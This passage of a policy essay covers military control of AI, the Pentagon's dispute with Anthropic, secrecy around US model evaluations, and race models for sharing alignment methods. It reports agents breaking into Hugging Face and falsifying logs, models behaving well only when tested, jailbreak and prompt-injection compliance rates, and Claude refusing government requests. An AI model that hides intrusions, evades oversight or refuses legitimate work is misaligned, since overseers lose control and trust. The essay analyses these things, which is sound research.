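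The memorandum gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but the deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published update. The civil-liberties group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Control will matter more if people make fewer of the decisions. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the American military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also wrote that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a person always stays in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both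 statements could be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice.

The Chinese government uses similar language in public. Its December 2021 position paper on military AI called for weapon systems to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. Sam Bresnick, who reviewed Chinese-language journal articles for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2024, found that Chinese defence experts also worried about how far they could trust military AI. Both sources suggest that the Chinese armed forces have the same reasons as the Americans to want better control, though neither shows what they demand of their suppliers.

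### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic both wanted a model that followed instructions, but they disagreed about who should ultimately decide what those instructions were.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

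Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. His first argument is about controllability and appeals to a standard in the Pentagon's own rules. The second is a political judgment that the law permits too much, which is harder for a supplier to impose on an elected government.

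Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In his view, the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide how the country fights, within the law. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the practical case for this view: a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty about a system that a mission depends on.

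On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation restricted what the Pentagon and its contractors could use, and a separate export-control order covered foreign access to Anthropic's models.

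Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for expecting sabotage. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

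The government first claimed that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. It later backed away from this claim and did not rebut Anthropic's technical evidence. Once a model is delivered, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts, and a new version must pass government testing before it replaces the old one. Even the two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

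In Washington, the federal appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a piece on a conservative opinion site, explains that the law in this case is broader, covering "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the issue is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

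Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

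The majority's concern about future models is more persuasive than the original claim about sabotage, because a developer decides what its next model will refuse. The Pentagon can test for refusals before it accepts the model, but no test covers every order a commander might give.

Some of the judges' other worries apply to the whole industry. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" at the hearing in May, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If unpredictability is the problem, the Pentagon needs better interpretability and evaluation whichever company it buys from.

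Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. If so, several companies already know how to train a model that follows military orders, and the Pentagon can get one without protecting any one company's method.

### Why an army may reject a developer's refusals

Developers use much the same training to make a model follow instructions and to make it refuse harmful requests. They decide which requests count as harmful, usually with the public in mind, but a military analyst's job requires asking about bombs, poisons and planned attacks.

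Claude has refused some government requests, though the evidence is mixed. PJ Media reports that the record in the appeals case describes Claude refusing requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, apart from the negotiations over restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. The court described one incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which the public version of Claude refused some prompts and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

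An army has good reasons to want control over what its models refuse. A soldier who refuses an order may face a court martial, which can decide whether the order was lawful, but a model can't be court-martialed, and the developer that trained it to refuse is outside the chain of command. There may also be no time to appeal a refusal during an operation.

The reasons armed forces need control over their AI systems give weaker support for removing all refusals. A fully obedient system would help an officer attempting a coup or an enemy who captured it. An army could instead train its models to refuse orders that break its own rules of engagement, and it would need alignment methods to do so. It can therefore reject the limits a developer chooses and still want the developer's techniques.

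### Whether better control makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that the techniques that make AI controllable also raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI might seek power and take control from humanity if it had goals its designers did not intend, but one that did what its operators wanted could let a small group dominate everyone else. The second danger depends on alignment having largely succeeded, because a would-be dictator cannot carry out a long plan with a system that does not reliably follow it.

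They do not think this tradeoff follows from the definition of alignment. If a system were aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders for it to harm. Partial alignment might also prevent an AI takeover without making the system a dependable tool for a dictator. Whether reducing one danger increases the other therefore depends on how the techniques work in practice.

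Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine two groups of techniques. RLHF and similar methods make models more helpful, including to people with harmful aims, and a designer can use them to replace a model's original goals with malicious ones. Steering a model's activations can make it more or less honest. The danger also depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone who can send it prompts can try to jailbreak it, but using RLHF on it requires permission to fine-tune it, and steering it requires access to its internal activations. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone all three kinds of access.

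Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its operators' current goals but may not follow when those goals change, whereas dynamic alignment means adapting to those changes. An army needs dynamic alignment because its orders change daily, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it carries the greater risk of misuse. The same applies to corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct its goals, because whoever gains control of the system can correct them too. They see robustness research as a possible exception, since it makes existing behaviour more stable without directly giving the system new goals.

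Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that the argument has limits. They discuss only a few techniques and a hypothetical technology, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". Still, the basic mechanism is real, and InstructGPT's advice to the shoplifter was a minor example of it. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be in a weapon or an intelligence system.

Their paper supports classification less than it might seem to. Secrecy would reduce the number of people who could misuse a technique, but it would leave the technique with some of the potential misusers they worry about, including an AI's own designers and governments that coerce those designers. They place more hope in measures that could reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race to build AGI and requiring independent risk assessments, which would be harder to carry out if the methods being assessed were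 secret.

### The objection from safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubt that armed forces are being offered good enough control over AI systems. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", which they define as taking terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from established engineering, loosening their meaning, and using them to speed up the military's adoption of AI under lower safety standards.

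Safety engineers first ask how much risk society will accept, then gather evidence that a system stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, who helped found the field after working on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought technologists in a democracy should estimate the risk and let society's representatives decide what is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI has no agreed limit, so companies in effect set their own.

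The June memorandum partly supports them. It defines reliability as performing "without failure, under given conditions" but gives no failure rate that would disqualify a system, so a supplier could call a model reliable after 180 runs without a failure or after 30,000.

Their account of motives is less convincing as a general rule, since Anthropic refused a military use on safety grounds and lost business as a result. They could fairly reply that the company had already supplied its models for intelligence and cyber work. Their doubts about the evidence matter more to the debate about secrecy. If a method only makes a system appear controllable, an army gains little from the method and may take dangerous risks by trusting it.

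### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has faced related questions about how to control its nuclear weapons and whether to help other countries control theirs. By 1960, many American weapons were in Europe, some on allied aircraft and under light guard. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered that the weapons there be fitted with permissive action links, which are locks inside a nuclear weapon that prevent anyone from arming it without the right code. The first were fairly simple combination locks, while later versions used electronic codes and could disable a weapon after several wrong attempts.

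American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could start a war. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech at an arms-control conference in Michigan. The Soviet Union later built its own locks. But in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for help with the technology, fearing that helping would reveal details of American warheads. After September 2001, the Bush administration helped Pakistan guard its weapons but did not give it the locks.

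Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that the explanation lies in the complexity of the technology as well as in political relations. A speech can convey the idea of a simple lock, but a more advanced lock is part of the weapon's design, and engineers need long contact with one another to pass on the practical knowledge behind it. Such contact can expose secrets about the weapon, so it requires considerable trust between the two countries' scientists.

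The comparison with alignment fails because a lock adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power, while alignment can make an AI system much more useful to its operator. The United States could help the Soviet Union control its weapons without making them more powerful. Sharing an alignment method might make a rival's AI more useful as well as safer, so it is harder to decide whether to share.

A lock also has a much simpler task. It checks whether someone has entered the right code, and engineers can test it against a precise specification. Alignment has to govern what a system does in situations its designers did not foresee. Unlike a lock, a model can also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

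The reason for refusing China also applies poorly to alignment research. A detailed account of an advanced lock could reveal how a warhead works, but researchers can describe RLHF or a probe without revealing anything about a particular weapon, and they have already published both. Ding's point about practical knowledge may still apply to training the largest models, where some of the skill is unwritten and held by a few hundred engineers. Classifying papers would not control that skill unless the government also controlled where the engineers worked and whom they talked to.

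## What evaluation results reveal about a country's AI

Most published alignment research explains how to do something, such as train a reward model or build a probe. An evaluation result describes how well a specific model performs, so a rival can use it as intelligence even if it offers no technique worth copying. The United States began to restrict this kind of information in 2026, partly for reasons other than security.

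### What a rival can learn from a test

A detailed result can show a rival how capable a model is, how hard the testers worked to elicit that capability, where the model fails and which of its defences do not work. If the testers also publish a threshold, the rival learns what level of ability their government considers dangerous.

The US government has published much of this information about Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, tests AI models for the government, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks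 than DeepSeek's best. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When tested with a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. An attacker could use those figures to choose targets, and DeepSeek could use them to decide what to fix.

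A later assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, measures the gap between the two countries more exactly. CAISI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that:

P(model solves task) = σ(θ − δ)

CAISI then converted the models' abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI put the Chinese lag at about eight months, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested about two months. Chinese officials who relied on the company's figures would have learned from CAISI's evaluation that they were further behind than they thought.

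The comparison also revealed how American models performed. GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46 per cent. NIST also published the token budget, which indicates roughly how hard CAISI had pushed the models.

### Three attempts out of ten

The British AI Security Institute's tests on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, show how much a reader can infer from a single result. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes Anthropic's model as the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

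A success rate of 30 per cent over ten attempts is only a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. An attacker can also try more than once. If the true rate is 30 per cent and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, although defenders on a real network might notice the first failure.

Readers can also use the average to work out how far Mythos Preview got in its seven failed runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, which leaves an average of 17 or 18 steps for each failure. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's failed attempts therefore got only slightly further than a typical attempt by the older model, and most of its lead came from the three runs it finished.

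AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit, so a rival should treat the result as a minimum. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack the industrial ones.

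AISI's next report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave GPT-5.5 the same score of 3 out of 10, so readers learned that at least two American companies had reached this level. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones 6 times out of 10 and Cooling Tower 3 times. With so few attempts, the first improvement could be luck, but the two results together suggest that the model had improved.

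AISI's published results omit which steps the model failed to complete, what commands it used and how Anthropic trained it, so a foreign government could not use them to build a comparable model. Both that government and a British hospital could use the results to decide how urgently to secure their own networks. AISI ended its first report by advising organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs.

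### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns defence, including a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 3 deals with testing.

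That section gives three departments 60 days to develop the classified cyber benchmark: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cyber-defence agency, CISA). They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department (acting through NIST). The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing models' hacking skills.

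The order uses this benchmark to define a "covered frontier model". The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The public text contains no score, quantity of computing power or list of dangerous tasks. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

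Developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out reading the section as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

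Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent, or that hid its objectives from its developer, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order does not cover alignment methods, but it might affect alignment research indirectly if government testers invented a better way to elicit hacking skills and kept it secret as part of the benchmark.

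### What the government withheld

Officials then withheld more than the order required, though some of what they did is known only from reporters' unnamed sources.

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites "people familiar with the matter" and names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. A White House spokeswoman said on the record that the whole administration was "working closely together", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The halt is better supported than the account of who ordered it, because AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, also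 reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August.

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but that the White House would not publish the final version. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Both the benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified, according to the article.

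The framework's contents are known only from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites them as saying that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and keep detailed logs. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering whether to include them later.

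Companies do not have to disclose that they take part in the White House framework for testing AI models, and nobody has to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said publicly that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the government was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the White House science office soon produced 132 pages, with nearly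 everything blacked out.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, goes through the government's index:

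| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

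The government claimed the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 permits officials to classify a document after a member of the public has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official directing or taking part in the decision. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims as of early November.

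By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP. Two unnamed former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

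CAISSI was still publishing some material. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their operator's limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices cover monitoring, shutdown and testing controls with both people and AI systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from 24 November, invites public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI system. The government was therefore withholding its assessments of particular models while still publishing advice on how to test and control them, and only the advice is alignment research in the sense that matters for classification.

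### Security, politics and office rivalry

Some of the secrecy has a clear security purpose. Developers and foreign governments could train models on the cyber benchmark if they had it. Foreign hackers with a list of trusted partners would know where to look for copies of a model, or access to it, while only those partners can use it.

The security case for stopping CAISI's reports is weaker. CAISI published GPT-5.5's hacking score on 1 May, a month before the order, so the government did not then regard such a number as secret. Officials may have changed their minds because models like Mythos Preview had become much better at hacking. But the Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and some were upset that the order gave CAISI's work to a new group.

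Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes other interventions that are hard to explain as protecting sensitive test results. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason. This doesn't prove that the halt in June had the same motive, and the people who spoke to the Journal may have favored one side in the dispute.

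Politics also influenced what the government published. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek assessment as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI chose the benchmarks for its V4 Pro assessment before seeing the results, and its figures may be sound. But if a government publishes only its rivals' failures, outsiders get a misleading picture even if every number is right.

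Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. That rule does not apply to an instruction not to publish, because no one has to classify the report or identify the damage its release would do. The halt at CAISI could therefore hide an assessment that would not qualify for even the lowest level of classification.

### What others still disclose

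AISI kept publishing detailed results, including for American models. Developers also publish some findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some and not disclosed them, so the cards are poor evidence about the quality of its work. They do show that a British agency's findings about American models reached the public despite American secrecy.

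The three kinds of publisher have different incentives. CAISI had a mandate to compare American models with Chinese ones, and its superiors wanted the American models to do better. AISI does not sell models but depends on developers for early access, which they can withdraw. A developer knows its own model best, but it has a product to sell and chooses what goes in the system card.

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An unnamed senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed part of this to a parliamentary committee, saying that AISI had not had access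 to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 but had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of American organisations.

### Whether the secrecy is worth its cost

The best argument for secrecy concerns offensive hacking. A writer at Semafor sees the framework mainly as a way for the US government to learn early what new models can do, knowledge that could help with both attack and defence and that any government would want to keep private. If the NSA learns that a model can break into a type of network, publishing the result would encourage rivals to secure those networks before the NSA could exploit them.

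That advantage shrinks once a company releases the model, because a foreign government can then open an account and run its own tests. It lasts longer for a model like Mythos 5.1, which few organisations can use, and for tests of a model without its safeguards, which outsiders cannot repeat. There is therefore a reasonable case for delaying some results, but not for withholding all assessments of public models indefinitely.

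Evaluators have good reason to hide test questions so that developers can't game the tests, but they can still publish the results, as NIST plans to do for its testbed with private data. Scale AI, a company that works with CAISSI, took the same approach in October with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It withheld the data but published results from about 30 frontier models. The best models answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous, so the company disclosed a weakness in their safeguards as well as their skill in chemistry.

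Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute similarly told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The seven-page framework might include security arrangements that would help a thief, such as where the government stores models, but officials could redact those. A rival would gain little from knowing who decides whether a model qualifies or how a company can object, but companies that were not at the August meeting need to know both.

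Secrecy also makes errors in the tests harder to find. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that a test which checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made in the process. If the classified benchmark has a flaw like this, only the government's testers and the few people they share it with can notice. AISI, by contrast, publishes enough about its ranges for outsiders to object that the simulated networks had no defenders.

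Secrecy may also alarm rivals. A foreign government that knows the NSA has a secret threshold for dangerous hacking ability, but not which AI models have reached it or what they can do, has reason to prepare for the worst. Publishing the results would not always reassure that government, since in some formal models of technology races, knowing a rival's capability raises the risk. But a published result such as 3 out of 10 on an undefended network would at least give it some information about the AI model's limits.

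## Whether a country at war would share or withhold alignment methods

A country that has developed an alignment method, such as a better way to detect hidden objectives in AI systems, can publish it, offer it privately to its rival or keep it secret. Sharing it might prevent an accident with the rival's AI systems that would harm other countries too, but it might also make those systems better weapons.

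### The basic calculation

Sharing a method is worthwhile if:

Δp × H > C

Here Δp is the fall in the probability that the rival has a serious accident, H is the harm such an accident would do to the country that shares the method, and C is the harm that the rival's gain in capability would do to that country. H excludes damage that stays inside the rival's borders. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real method, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

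Suppose the rival has a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would do 1,000 units of harm to the sharing country. An honesty test would cut that chance to 1.5 per cent, so sharing it is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units. The test would add very little to the rival's capability and do the sharing country 1 unit of harm, so the country would gain by sharing it. A new way to train models from feedback would cut the chance to 1 per cent, which is worth 10 units, but it would also make the rival's models much more useful, which would do 40 units of harm. The country would lose by sharing this method even if it removed the whole risk, because that would be worth only 20 units.

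The country should share only the honesty test, even though the feedback method does twice as much for safety. Capability yield therefore matters at least as much as safety value, so it helps to sort alignment research by yield. However, a rival has less reason to adopt a method that makes its models safer but no more useful, so it may ignore the methods that the country loses least by sharing.

The rival may also find the feedback method without help. If withholding it has only a 25 per cent chance of keeping it from the rival, withholding saves 7.5 units on average instead of 30. The harm secrecy does at home does not shrink in the same way. If that harm exceeds 7.5 units, the country should publish.

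A country that withholds its methods may provoke its rival to do the same. DeepSeek published how it trained R1, and Alibaba's researchers published their gate for attention heads, so American developers can use both. If an American secrecy policy led Chinese companies to stop publishing, American developers would also lose access to future methods like these, a loss the formula leaves out.

### Risk compensation

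A rival that has the method might use more AI systems, or use them in riskier places, because they are safer. Economists call this risk compensation, and the calculation so far leaves it out. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the lives saved. Later research on seat belts found a much weaker effect, so riskier behaviour does not always cancel the whole safety gain.

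Suppose a method halves the chance of an accident from 2 to 1 per cent each time the rival puts a major new system into service. If the rival still introduces one system a year, its yearly risk also halves. If it responds by introducing two, the yearly risk returns to about 2 per cent. With three, it is about 3 per cent, so sharing the method has made an accident more likely. The country that shared it also faces a stronger rival, because the rival has three new systems instead of one.

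The size of the effect depends on what is holding the rival back. A safety method will not much speed up a rival that lacks chips or money, but if its commanders are leaving systems unused because they do not trust them, better control removes that obstacle. Armed forces are more likely than most users to hold back for this reason, so risk compensation could be strong in the case that worries governments most.

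Methods that fix problems in a model can let its owner use it sooner, but methods that detect problems may delay its use. An audit that finds a hidden objective, for example, gives the owner a reason to wait.

### What war changes

Helping a rival is more dangerous during a war. If the United States and China were fighting, better Chinese AI might help China sink American ships. In peacetime, it may reduce American companies' sales, but American customers can also benefit from it.

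Governments at war also focus more on the short term. A government that fears losing this year will care less about an accident that might happen in five years, while the enemy can use a gain in capability immediately.

War reduces trust, so an army offered a safety method by its enemy may suspect a trap or a hidden backdoor. The army can test whether the method improves performance much more easily than whether it prevents rare disasters, so it may adopt only the parts that improve performance. Sharing would then give the enemy the full performance gain but bring only some of the safety benefit.

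But an accident could also do more harm during a war. An AI agent built to attack computer networks might escape its operators and spread to hospitals and power grids in both countries while the two governments were hardly speaking. Agents have already broken into systems outside their tests. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

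The table extends the earlier example to wartime. In the two wartime cases, the capability cost is five times as high. The enemy has a 40 per cent chance of adopting the safety part of the honesty test, and only half the benefit comes soon enough to matter, so risk falls by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5.

| Case | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Harm from an accident | Benefit of sharing | Cost of sharing | Better choice |
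|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty test in peacetime | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | Share |
| Feedback method in peacetime | 1.0 | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | Withhold |
| Honesty test in wartime | 0.1 | 2,000 | 2 | 5 | Withhold |
| Honesty test in wartime, if an accident could spread widely | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | Share |

War therefore makes withholding more likely but does not always justify it. On the same assumptions, the country should share the feedback method with an enemy only if an accident would do more than 100,000 units of harm.

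A country at war can also benefit from some of its enemy's accidents. Japan had no reason to help the US Navy fix the kind of torpedo that circled back and sank the *Tang*, the submarine that had fired it. A country at war would want enemy drones to crash and enemy models to misread orders, as long as the damage stayed on the enemy's side, so it would have good reason to withhold methods that make systems reliable. It would have much more reason to share ways of halting or containing a system that had escaped, since that system could harm it next.

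### What formal models of races show

The calculation treats the rival's accident risk as fixed, but rivals also choose how much risk to take. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice as a race between n teams to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

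A team gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The safety level that teams choose depends on what they know. In each case it cannot go above 1:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses s = μ / (n × e).
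- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + (n − 1) × e).
- If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place.

The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give for a race between two teams.

| μ | Enmity, e | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
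|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more teams, more enmity and more information all tend to increase the danger. Information can increase it because a leader that learns its lead is tiny has to give up nearly all its safety precautions to stay ahead. But real laboratories already know roughly how capable their own systems are, so a government deciding what to disclose should compare the last two columns, which show the effect of also learning about a rival. This knowledge raises the danger in one row, lowers it in another and makes no difference in the third.

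In the formula for a race with full information, enmity also lowers the safety level that the leader chooses. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 if enmity (e) is 0.5, but only 0.3 if e is 1. If war raises enmity that much, the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent with no change in anyone's technology.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled a race in which rivals trade safety for speed and chance plays a part in who wins. They found that information does not always increase the danger, and that its effect depends on conditions such as how much a lead in capability affects who wins. This is plausible because a team gains less by cutting safety for a little extra speed if luck may decide the race anyway.

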